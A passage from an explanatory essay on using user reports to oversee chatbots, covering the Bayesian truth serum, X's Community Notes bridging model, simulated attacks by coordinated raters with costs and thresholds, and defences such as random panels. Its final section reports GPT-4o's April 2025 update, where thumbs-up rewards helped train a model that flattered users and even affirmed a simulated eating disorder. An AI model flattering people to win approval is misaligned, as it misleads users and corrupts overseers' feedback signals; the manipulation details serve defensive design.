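BTS can also produce odd scores when its assumptions fail. Lehmann describes a study in which experts forecast Australian oil prices by choosing a range. Predictions of a rise of 11% to 25%, or of 51% or more, received high scores, but predictions of a rise of 26% to 50% received a negative one. A developer that asked users to rate harm on a five-point scale could get equally odd results, and would struggle to persuade anyone that the scores measured honesty.

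### Asking chatbot users for forecasts

Usually only one user sees a given chatbot answer, so the original BTS fits a survey about experiences better than the thumbs-down button. A developer could ask 2,000 users whether the chatbot had agreed with something they later found to be false, and what percentage of users they thought would say yes. Each user's experience would be their private signal. The survey could estimate what share of users had noticed this problem, but it would miss those who still believed the false claim.

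The second question is a burden, since few users answer even the first. Weaver and Prelec suggest asking a small random group for forecasts and using these to score everyone else's answers. The developer could ask 200 of the 2,000 users to forecast and the other 1,800 to answer only the first question. It should then compare the two groups' answers to check whether forecasting changed them.

Users also need to believe that answering honestly is their best strategy. They might accept this from researchers, but a company that asks for complaints about its own product has an interest in the answers. The company would also have to explain why honest people can lose points. In the first example, the 70% of readers who said "fine" all got negative scores, though most or all of them may have been sincere. A user who gets a negative "truth score" for an honest answer will feel accused of lying and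 may stop reporting.

Scores become more informative when totalled over many questions. Among Weaver and Prelec's participants, total scores had a correlation of −0.60 with the share of invented items people claimed to recognise. The three people with the lowest totals had also given some implausible answers, such as recognising an obscure rum but not Jim Beam. A developer could use totals to identify careless members of a regular panel, but it would need to know who gave each answer. Weaver and Prelec warn that this makes BTS poorly suited to stigmatised subjects, where anonymity may encourage honesty more than money does. Reports from users whose chatbots encouraged them to harm themselves clearly fall into this category.

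No version of BTS can correct a sincere mistake. Weaver and Prelec invented a grammatical term, "interjunction", and 54% of the people who received BTS still claimed to recognise it, probably because it resembles "interjection". Invented legal precedents and medical terms can also convince people because they resemble real ones.

### When a bloc answers both questions

Like peer prediction, BTS assumes that respondents care only about their scores, as Prelec states. A coordinated group that wants a particular result can lie in both its answers and its forecasts.

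Suppose 1,000 readers judge a harmless output, and a bloc of 100 attackers all flag it and forecast that only 1% of readers will do so. Mistaken flags from honest readers bring the share of flags to 19%, far above what most readers forecast, so the scoring rule rewards flagging. Even after the penalty for their very inaccurate forecasts, bloc members score 0.32 each, while honest readers who said "fine" score −0.11.

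The surprisingly popular rule is even easier to manipulate, at least in one direction. The table shows what share of a large panel a bloc must make up to change the result if everyone else is honest. A bloc that lies in both its answers and its forecasts predicts that nobody will give its preferred answer.

| The bloc's aim | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule, false answers only | Surprisingly popular rule, false answers and forecasts |
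|---|---|---|---|
| Make a harmless output count as harmful | 44% | 3% | 3% |
| Make a harmful output count as fine | 44% | 63% | 36% |

The bloc can easily cause false alarms because honest readers already flag 10% of harmless outputs and forecast a flag rate of only 13% on average. A few extra flags are enough to push the flag rate above the forecast, whether or not the bloc lies about what it expects. To hide real harm, the bloc needs a much larger share of the panel, and false forecasts help it a lot.

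The developer can stop a bloc from distorting the forecasts by choosing who makes them. In the table, this raises the share a bloc needs to hide a harmful output from 36% to 63%, which is better than a majority vote. It does almost nothing against false alarms, so staff should read a surprisingly popular complaint before the developer acts on it. Used this way, the rule can bring expert minorities to the staff's attention without letting a bloc of 3% control the model.

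Sincere disagreement between groups is harder to plan for. In the experiments by Frank and colleagues, the money tempted everyone in the same direction, towards reporting more heads or higher dice rolls. They say BTS might perform worse in surveys of Democrats and Republicans on a polarised issue, but they didn't test this. If a panel had to judge whether a chatbot's answer about immigration was biased, readers on each side could honestly expect their own verdict to be surprisingly common. The result would then depend on which side had underestimated the other, which wouldn't show whether the answer was biased.

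## Bridging-based rating: counting agreement across groups

When readers disagree about whether a chatbot's answer about immigration was biased, their disagreement may only reflect their politics. *Bridging-based rating* gives weight to agreement among people who usually disagree. If readers on opposite political sides both object to the answer, their politics probably isn't the reason.

The largest system of this kind is X's Community Notes, in which contributors rate each other's notes on posts as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if contributors with different viewpoints find it helpful.

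### The model, term by term

The system converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. It then predicts the rating that rater u will give note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is an overall mean, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, iₙ is the note's quality, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The last term is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

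Contributors never state their politics. Software estimates all these values together from the ratings, by minimising

Σ(r − r̂)² + 5λ(μ² + Σiᵤ² + Σiₙ²) + λ(Σfᵤ² + Σfₙ²)

The first part is the squared prediction error over all ratings. The other two are penalties on large values (regularisation), which keep a few ratings from having too much influence on the results. Because the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the software attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a note counts as helpful if its quality term is at least 0.40, as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower, and as "needs more ratings" otherwise. X also holds back notes whose viewpoint term is at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

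For a single note, the model amounts to the best-fitting straight line on a graph with each rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and their rating on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint. Its height at viewpoint zero is the rating the note would get from someone with no leaning.

Suppose ten raters at +0.5 approve of a note and two at −0.5 reject it. The average rating is 0.83. Ignoring leniency and the penalties, the line rises from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5, so it is 0.5 at viewpoint zero. Now suppose there are six raters on each side, and five on each side approve. The average is still 0.83, but the line is flat, so it is also 0.83 at viewpoint zero.

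To get the quality term, the software subtracts the overall mean, which is about 0.17 on X according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. The penalties then shrink the result. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on quality has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that are neutral about the note. For raters of average leniency, the two notes compare as follows:

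| | Ten approvals from one side, two rejections from the other | Five of six approve on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Height of the line at viewpoint zero | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Quality term without penalties | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Quality term with penalties | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Quality term with twice as many ratings | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The second note narrowly misses the threshold with 12 ratings and passes with 24. The first can't pass no matter how many ratings arrive in the same proportions.

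An approval can even lower a note's score. Suppose a very lenient rater (+0.3) shares the note's viewpoint (+0.2). Together with the overall mean, these give a predicted rating of 0.67 before the note's quality is included. Her approval, a rating of 1, exceeds that by only 0.33, which could pull the note's score from just above 0.40 to below it.

### What raters gain from honesty

Unlike peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, this procedure combines ratings but does not reward honesty. A Community Notes contributor who thinks a note is accurate but embarrassing for her party loses no money by rating it unhelpful.

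Bridging corrects for predictable bias. If a rater always marks down notes from the other side, the software assigns her a viewpoint that accounts for this, so her rejection of another such note has little effect on its quality score, while her approval of one has a large effect. Raters can therefore be quite partisan without ruining the result, provided both sides take part.

The system gives contributors some reason to conform. Truong and colleagues describe a filter that excludes people if less than two thirds of their ratings match the eventual outcomes. Someone who wants to keep her influence may therefore rate a note as she expects others to, much like a reader paid for output agreement. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that this kind of moderation pushes minority raters towards the majority's view.

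### How many good notes get through

By January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.9% of these had the status "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% needed more ratings. Yet 59.7% of the individual ratings were "helpful". The 88.1% includes notes that hardly anyone had rated as well as notes that divided raters, and some of them surely deserved to stay hidden, so this figure isn't an error rate.

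To measure errors, Truong and colleagues simulated notes of preset quality and honest raters. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of the notes it should have shown. The researchers then made the data as sparse as X's, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters who each rated fewer than 1% of them. The share wrongly suppressed stayed above 40% as they varied the raters' leniency and the polarisation of raters and notes, although they reported 30% to 40% for a baseline with no polarisation. It passed 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others.

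The model is therefore sound when it has enough data, and most of the errors come from estimating millions of viewpoints and leniencies from sparse ratings. The simulation follows the algorithm's assumptions, including a single viewpoint axis, so real raters who don't fit them could cause further errors.

With no polarisation, the notes the algorithm showed were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones it should have shown. But when the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it showed fell short of the standard. Evidence from X is more reassuring, at least for COVID-19 vaccines. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on the subject to be accurate.

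X's designers chose this balance deliberately. *Community Notes by X* quotes their original paper as saying that they "particularly value precision", meaning they would rather display few bad notes than show every good one. The tradeoff is low coverage. In October 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard examined false claims about the US midterm elections and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

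For AI oversight, this balance suits decisions that affect everyone, such as a rollback, better than it suits the search for new failures. A developer that investigated only the reports that passed a bridging test would miss most of the valid ones. It would also be a mistake to treat a report that "needs more ratings" as one that readers rejected.

### Publishing by precedent

Since November 2025, X has also run a second model, the *Gaussian scorer*, which can publish notes with fewer ratings. X's full system also includes separate models for particular topics and groups of users, and a waiting period in which a newly approved note can gather more ratings before it appears.

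Laprevotte argues that the 0.40 threshold still partly measures popularity. He examined 529,847 notes that had passed every other test in X's core model. About a third would have reached 0.40 if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never get those ratings. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

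In November 2026 he proposed comparing each new note with X's earlier decisions. His rule describes the evidence for a note with eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint axis. These are the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the centre. The rule publishes a note if

- its evidence is at least as good on all eight numbers as that of five notes X has already published;
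- no note that X rejected has evidence at least as good on all eight;
- its total support is worth about eight typical ratings or more;
- all this would remain true if one more rater strongly opposed it.

He tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, of which X had published 91,670. The rule published 75% of those, typically about an hour sooner, and added 35,945 others. He judged the additions by ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These people are less likely to have sought out a subject they feel strongly about. They rated the additions helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes.

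If X used both systems together, it would therefore publish 39% more notes, with somewhat lower average quality. About a third of the notes the rule added early no longer qualified once all the ratings were in, so X would need to keep checking them. The rule would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published.

Precedents could work better for AI reports than for notes, because the developer could choose reports that its staff had investigated and confirmed. X's precedents are decisions by its own algorithm, so the new rule can repeat that algorithm's mistakes. A new AI report would pass if readers supported it at least as strongly as they had supported several of the confirmed reports.

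### What an AI panel would rate

Community Notes depends on many people seeing the same post. Meta's similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, described in *Community Notes*, doesn't allow notes on private posts or messages. Most chatbot conversations are private too, so a developer would need the kind of panel described earlier.

The panel could rate the chatbot's answer or the user's complaint about it. Rating the complaint is closer to Community Notes, and it gives readers something specific to check if the complaint identifies the mistake, as in "this answer gives an adult dose for a six-year-old," rather than just saying "this answer is harmful." Andreou and Sirivianos cite a finding that a link to an outside source more than doubles the odds that a rater will judge a note helpful. A reporting form should therefore have a space for evidence, though a user who has none may still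 be right.

Rating every complaint would take too many people. With X's settings, even a complaint that all readers endorse needs nine ratings to pass. The chatbot in the earlier example received 100,000 reports a day, which would require 900,000 ratings a day. By June 2026, after more than five years, X's public data contained about 213 million usable ratings, an average of a little under 110,000 a day. But if software sorted each day's reports into 500 clusters and the panel rated three typical complaints from each, 13,500 ratings would be enough.

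The software also can't infer that two readers usually disagree unless they have rated some of the same things or are linked through others who have. Meta counts a contributor's ratings only after the first ten. Panel members should probably all start by rating the same set of complaints, chosen by the developer to reveal differences between readers.

### Who forms the groups

The software groups raters by whatever divides them most, which on X is mainly politics. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared X's ratings with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that the algorithm captures the main political divide.

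People who rate chatbot answers might divide along different lines. Some dislike any refusal to answer, while others want more caution. Some enjoy a warm, admiring chatbot that others find manipulative. The axis of disagreement also depends on what the developer asks people to rate. A panel that mostly sees answers about elections will produce a political axis, which may be useless for judging complaints about flattery.

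A single axis may not be enough. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's basic model with two axes, using the 213 million ratings. The second axis reduced the model's error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third axis reduced it by only 0.3%. They interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that were least divisive on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that were most divisive on it.

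Adding an axis wouldn't be enough to get those notes published, because their quality scores are low in both versions of the model. X would also have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divides or only one. An AI developer would have the same choice. If left-wing and right-wing readers who all love their chatbot agree that a flattering answer is fine, their agreement crosses a political divide that has little to do with the complaint. To learn whether the flattery is harmful, the developer needs agreement between chatbot enthusiasts and sceptics.

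The developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by defining the groups itself. A hospital could require support from both doctors and patients before it acts on a complaint about an AI scribe. Predefined groups are easier to explain than an inferred axis and need far fewer ratings, but they cover only the divides that the hospital thought of.

### A harm that few people recognise

Suppose a chatbot's answer contains a coded insult that members of a small religious community recognise and almost nobody else does. A member reports it, and the developer shows the report to a panel of 100 people, ten of whom belong to the community. All ten endorse the report, and the other 90 see nothing wrong.

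The average rating is 0.10. Bridging's effect depends on whether the viewpoint axis separates the community from everyone else. If it does, with the ten members at +0.5 and the others at −0.5, the line again crosses viewpoint zero at 0.5, much better than the average. But the quality term is only 0.33 before penalties and the slope is far too steep, so the report fails. If the software places viewpoint zero closer to the majority, the score falls back towards the average. If the axis is political and the ten members are spread evenly along it, the line is flat at 0.10, and their agreement looks like a few random mistakes. Truong and colleagues mention race, gender, age and socioeconomic status as differences that a single axis can miss.

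Bridging protects minorities much better when the majority complains. Suppose 90 readers endorse a complaint that a frank answer about safer sex between men is offensive, and ten gay readers find the answer useful. A majority vote would uphold the complaint. If the axis separates the two groups, the line's value at the axis's zero point is 0.5, and the complaint fails. A minority that the model can identify therefore has something like a veto over other people's complaints, but it can't get its own complaints upheld without outside support.

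That rule is reasonable for deciding what to display on a public post but poor for deciding what to investigate, because some of the most useful reports will come from people who know something that others don't. The surprisingly popular rule handles such reports better, despite its weakness against coordinated false alarms.

A developer can also use the viewpoint term, which Community Notes treats as a reason to hold a note back. A steep slope with near-unanimous support at one end means that one group sees a problem and the other doesn't. Staff could send such reports to someone with the relevant background, such as a community organisation. This works only if the model has an axis on which the group stands out. Andreou and Sirivianos make a similar point about X's model, whose single axis can't show that a note has support from one end of a second axis.

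Small groups can also be at a disadvantage simply because few people rate their reports. Notes in Greek get a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate. For most languages, recruiting more raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

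### An error unrelated to politics

Whether a drug dose is wrong doesn't depend on the reader's politics. If raters' politics also has no effect on how they rate a complaint about the dose, the viewpoint term disappears and the quality term is just the average rating, corrected for leniency and the number of ratings.

This makes agreement easier to reach. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams and 21.7% about AI and technology, compared with 7.4% about elections and 6.7% about immigration. But agreement across political groups is weaker evidence here. Left-wing and right-wing readers can both believe a wrong dose because the answer sounds confident, and their politics gives them no reason to make different mistakes.

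The bridging rule can also do worse than a simple vote. In the running example, an output with three independent flags is 97% likely to be harmful. With X's settings, a correct complaint would need about 11 ratings from the same readers to pass. If readers are right only 55% of the time, like the medical trainees mentioned earlier, the average rating for a correct complaint is 0.55. Subtracting the mean of 0.17 leaves 0.38, so the complaint would typically fail however many people rated it. A majority vote among 1,000 readers with that accuracy would almost always be right, if their mistakes were independent.

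Lowering the threshold wouldn't help if only the pharmacists on the panel can recognise the error. If they make up 30% of readers and everyone else calls the answer fine, the average is 0.30. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the model gives all raters equal influence over a note's quality score once it has accounted for ideology. They propose adding a measure of each rater's quality. For an AI panel, spot checks by staff could provide that measure, as long as the developer keeps separate records for each subject, because a pharmacist's good record on drug doses is weak evidence that she can judge legal advice.

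Raters can also disagree for political reasons about facts that anyone could check. In June 2026 a false claim spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch. According to DiResta in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but X showed none of them because raters couldn't agree on verifiable facts. If a chatbot had made the same claim, a bridging panel might also have left the report unresolved. Staff could have settled it by looking up the count. Developers should therefore send checkable errors to someone who can check them, and use bridging for complaints that depend on values, such as bias or offensiveness.

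### Bridging and AI outputs so far

X is the obvious place to try bridging on a chatbot, because Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, answers users' questions in public posts. But the number of answers would make this difficult. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok gave 30,390 answers, typically within a minute. Only 968 of the posts displayed a note when the researchers collected their data, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Those notes were about the original posts. If people also had to rate notes on Grok's answers, they would have about thirty answers to consider for every post that displayed a note.

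Notes on the original posts can still improve Grok's answers. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Grok told some users that a fake video appeared to be real. After a note accepted by people with different viewpoints identified the video as fake, Grok cited the note 67 times to correct the claim, though it sometimes repeated the mistake, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). A developer could similarly give its own chatbot access to reports that have passed a bridging test until the underlying problem is fixed.

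The most extensive use of bridging on AI outputs is in Community Notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote just over half of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, and human raters still decide which notes X shows. People can therefore screen a large quantity of AI writing this way when it is short, public and about a specific claim, but a long private conversation is none of these.

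Screening also doesn't stop a mistake from spreading if everyone can see notes that are still being rated. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an inaccurate note about a video of a No Kings protest that spread as a screenshot before contributors had finished rating it. A developer should keep unverified reports out of public view for the same reason.

Developers could also use bridging in training, by rewarding a chatbot for answers with a high quality term rather than a high average rating. A large group of like-minded users then couldn't pull the model towards its own preferences. This would help only if people with different viewpoints rated the same answer. Suppose a chatbot tells left-wing users that their views on taxes are correct and tells right-wing users the same about theirs. Both groups press thumbs-up, and if the developer pools those ratings as though they were about one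 behaviour, flattery will appear to have support from both sides. Showing each answer to both groups would reveal the problem, because each group would object to what the chatbot had told the other.

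## How bridging-based rating holds up against coordinated raters

Bridging limits the influence of a bloc whose members are all clearly on one side, because the software attributes their agreement to their shared viewpoint. It gives much less protection against people who reject good notes from every side, or against a group whose accounts only appear to disagree.

### Rejecting good notes

Truong and colleagues added dishonest raters to their simulation. These raters acted independently, judging poor notes honestly but reversing their ratings of notes that deserved to appear. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published none of the notes it should have, and every note it did publish fell short of the standard. When dishonest raters reversed their ratings only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

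Community Notes filters out raters who often disagree with the eventual outcomes, which should catch dishonest raters. In the simulation, this filter worked well while they made up less than 10% of raters, but failed when their share was larger. To see why, suppose a note has 24 ratings, spread evenly across the viewpoint axis. With X's settings, it needs about 72% approval to pass. If 80% of honest raters approve and only one or two dishonest raters reject it, the note passes and the filter counts those rejections as errors. But if 12% of all raters reject it dishonestly, approval drops to about 70% and the note fails. The dishonest rejections now match the outcome, so the filter doesn't count them as errors, and the raters who gave them go on to block other notes.

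Truong and colleagues also simulated raters who rejected only good notes from one side. In a population without polarisation, about 20% of raters doing this suppressed all the notes they targeted and left the other side's notes almost unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from a particular side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of their targets.

A sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side could reveal such a campaign. On X, this fall is hard to detect because the software's estimates of which side a note is on also become less accurate. An AI developer can sort complaints by subject without using the ratings, so it could more easily notice that its panel had stopped upholding complaints about, say, one government.

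Five per cent of X's raters would be more than 50,000 accounts. But the simulation matched raters to notes at random, whereas X lets people choose what to rate, so a group that cares about one note can send everyone there. Laprevotte simulated this by adding one rating from each of a few coordinated accounts to 10,000 unpublished notes and 10,000 published ones. For accounts with an established rating history, his reconstruction of X's core model gave these results:

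| Coordinated accounts | Unpublished notes they could get published | Published notes they could get removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

Coordinated raters can suppress notes far more easily than they can promote them, partly because many published notes only just pass. Laprevotte proposes publishing by precedent. Used alongside the core model, this would cut the share of notes that one account could remove to 5.6%, but five accounts could then get 17.7% of unpublished notes published. Neither set of figures accounts for X's other safeguards.

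### Agreement that only looks diverse

Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, studied promotion in more detail. They examined a weakness that arises because the software infers a rater's viewpoint only from her rating history. Accounts controlled by one group can therefore look like people who usually disagree, and the software may count their joint support as a real consensus.

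Researchers used X's data from January 2025 to calculate how many extra ratings it would take to push each recent note over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median, assuming the accounts could appear anywhere on the viewpoint axis. With the narrower range that the researchers achieved in a simulation, the figure was 7.0%. The worst notes were much harder to push over it. Fewer than ten ratings were enough for at most 1.0% of the bottom quarter, and for none of the notes that scored low enough to count as "not helpful".

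Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 a note, without accounting for other safeguards. Nearly all of that pays for phone service to keep ten accounts eligible. The estimate excludes the time needed to prepare the accounts, so a first attempt would cost more, but that would still deter few companies or governments.

### What happens on the live platform

These studies show how coordinated raters could affect the core algorithm, but they don't measure how often anyone manipulates Community Notes. Truong and colleagues invented their raters. Selvam and colleagues used real notes, but added hypothetical ratings and assumed that nobody else would respond. On X, a note attracts more ratings once it becomes visible, and those ratings may quickly remove a bad note.

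CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a note on one of his X posts as unhelpful. The note had been visible but lost that status after about 24 hours. CJR found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and another. Notes also lose their status when ordinary raters disagree, so the timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, and nobody outside Telegram knows how many subscribers acted on it.

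Results for X may not apply to Meta either. Meta started with X's open-source algorithm but now combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus", according to its submission to the Oversight Board, *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). Truong and colleagues couldn't test Meta's system because Meta doesn't give researchers access to its data or algorithm.

### X's safeguards and their costs

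X looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate scores without them and see which notes change a lot. This works best against a group that uses the same accounts repeatedly, because each new target adds to the pattern. But it can also flag honest people who share opinions and follow the same subjects, since they also rate the same notes in the same way. If a panel of users rated complaints about an AI system, the few who understood a specialised complaint could be mistaken for a coordinated group.

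A second check recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the new score is too low, the note has to wait for more ratings. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, show why X might want this check. About 20% of raters supply 80% of ratings, and on notes about political accounts' posts, the most active tenth were more polarised than everyone else. When the researchers removed the ten most active raters from the data, 4,587 of 152,565 visible notes (3%) lost their status.

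Nudo and colleagues conclude that the system is structurally unstable, but some notes may have fallen below the threshold simply because they had fewer ratings. Very active raters may also be the most conscientious. X's check keeps their ratings in the main calculation, so the downside is a delay for notes that depend on them.

X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint axis. This stops an openly one-sided group from publishing a note by itself, but adds little protection against a group whose accounts appear to be on both sides. It can also delay a good note in a small language community, where one side may have few active raters.

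Goyal and colleagues give more influence to raters whose ratings are estimated to follow the notes' quality scores more closely, after removing the effects of leniency and viewpoint. Their method matched the standard model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings in a test on 45 million ratings from 2024. It also reduced the damage from simulated attacks on notes with opposing viewpoints. But the quality scores come from the same ratings, so a large enough group could distort the scores used to judge its members. Goyal and colleagues say that their method weakens naive attacks but doesn't guarantee honesty.

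The simplest defences also burden honest contributors. Stricter identity checks make accounts more expensive but exclude some legitimate contributors. Tests to block automated accounts add work to every rating, and a higher threshold delays good notes. X could also stop publishing its code and ratings, which help attackers predict how the software will respond. But Truong, Selvam, Laprevotte and their colleagues all relied on this public material to find the weaknesses, and X has already adopted one defence from their research.

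### Asking people at random

That defence uses *solicited ratings*, which come from people X has asked to rate a note. X recalculates the note's score from these ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, the note can't appear as helpful.

Random selection makes an attack more expensive because the attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask. If X asks 1% of eligible people about a note, an average of one in 100 of the attacker's accounts will get a request. To get ten ratings into the sample, the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts instead of ten, which raises the estimated cost from about $30 to $3,000. Honest contributors can still rate any note they like.

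As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the filter can block a bad note but can't restore a good one that a group has rated down, so it does little to stop the easier attack in Laprevotte's table. Solicited ratings are also scarce. Laprevotte compared 11,498 notes that only his rule would have added with 11,680 that only a loosened version of one of X's newer models would have added. In the first group, 5.5% had enough solicited ratings to grade, compared with 28.8% in the second. Asking more people would improve coverage, but it would interrupt users more often and delay notes until replies came in.

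Using only solicited ratings would protect against suppression as well as promotion. An attacker would then need a large share of all raters, as in the simulations by Truong and colleagues. At $3 an account, 5% of X's raters would cost at least $150,000 a month.

This protection weakens if honest people ignore the requests. Suppose attackers control 100 accounts in a pool of 10,000 and always reply, while only 10% of honest members do. The attackers then supply about 9% of the replies (100 of every 1,090) with 1% of the accounts. Paying people to reply, whatever their verdict, would reduce this problem.

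### Letting anyone nominate and random people judge

The best use of this research for AI reports is to separate deciding which answers to review from deciding whether they are harmful. Anyone could flag an answer for review, but the developer would choose people at random from a panel to judge it, and nobody could volunteer for a particular case.

Meta already separates the two roles to some extent. Any user can request a note on a post, but only contributors can write and rate notes. If a post's author objects to a published note, different contributors get a chance to review it. But contributors can still pick notes from a feed, so members of an organised group can all rate the same one.

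Suppose a panel has 10,000 members who are right 90% of the time, as in the running example, and decides by majority. If anyone could join a vote, eight dishonest accounts would typically be enough to outvote nine honest readers. With random selection, the chance of a wrong verdict depends on the attackers' share of the whole panel:

| Attackers' share of the panel | Wrong verdicts with three judges | Wrong verdicts with nine judges |
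|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 1% (100 accounts) | 3.3% | 0.13% |
| 5% (500 accounts) | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| 20% (2,000 accounts) | 19% | 7.6% |

The figures apply both to clearing a harmful answer and to condemning a harmless one, provided honest judges make independent mistakes. For contested complaints, the developer could apply bridging to the judges' ratings instead of taking a majority vote. For complaints about a drug dose, it should choose judges at random from pharmacists. This pool would be much smaller, so each false account would have more influence and the developer would need to check members' credentials.

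Attackers who can't control the verdicts can still flood the panel with false flags. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 honest flags a day, 32% of them correct, and the panel judges 1,000 chosen at random. About 320 of those cases involve real harm. An attacker who adds 100,000 false flags cuts that to about 160, because about 500 of the cases judged each day are now the attacker's. With three honest judges per case, the panel would wrongly uphold about 14 of those 500. Nine judges per case would reduce that to about one every two days, but would take three times as much labour.

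If the false flags all make the same allegation, the developer can group them and have the panel judge a random 50. But it shouldn't ignore the whole group if all 50 turn out to be false, because an attacker might flood a subject with false flags to hide real complaints about it. If 1% of the flags in the group are genuine, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 50 contains none of them. Counting each person once and limiting new accounts would help, though an attacker with enough accounts could get around both.

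The developer can also reserve half of the panel's time for solicited nominations, which it gets by asking randomly chosen users whether anything was wrong with their last conversation. If those users are as accurate as the people who send flags, the panel would find about 160 real harms a day in this half of its time, even if almost every report in the open queue were false. Random sampling would rarely find very uncommon failures, so the developer would still need the open queue.

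If an attacker prompts the chatbot into giving harmful answers and submits the genuine transcripts, random judges offer no protection, because they would correctly call those answers harmful. The developer would still have to search its logs to find out how common the failure is.

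## What happens when user feedback trains the model

Every method so far treats reports as evidence about a system that stays the same while people judge it. That assumption fails when the developer also uses the reports as a training reward, because training then changes the system to get better reports. Better answers will improve the reports, but so will any other behaviour that people rate highly.

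Suppose 1,000 users press thumbs-down on accurate answers that contradict a rumour about a vaccine. If the developer uses these ratings to look for failures, a reviewer reads some of the conversations, sees that the answers were right and closes the case. If the developer uses the ratings as a reward, the model becomes less likely to give those answers, possibly without anyone at the company having read one.

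### The GPT-4o update

In the last stage of training, as OpenAI describes it, the model repeatedly writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The clicks were therefore probably one cause among several, though OpenAI called its assessment early.

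Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave a small group of users the new model. The company looked at measures such as their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no pre-release test tracked it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

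The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs clicks, which the model had also been trained on. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would also pass the test by flattering them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained publicly and posted examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Sam Altman called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Semafor, *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’*, 2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

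The favourable ratings and the complaints could both have been honest. Users who press thumbs-up are judging one answer, often about themselves, moments after reading it. Many of the people who complained had seen a series of answers, or a screenshot of an answer that flattered someone else. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Complaints could also explain what was wrong, which a click can't do. They exposed a fault that the ratings had helped to create, but they may have worked so well only because the change was sudden and blatant. If the flattery had increased slowly over a year, users would have had no recent version to compare it with.

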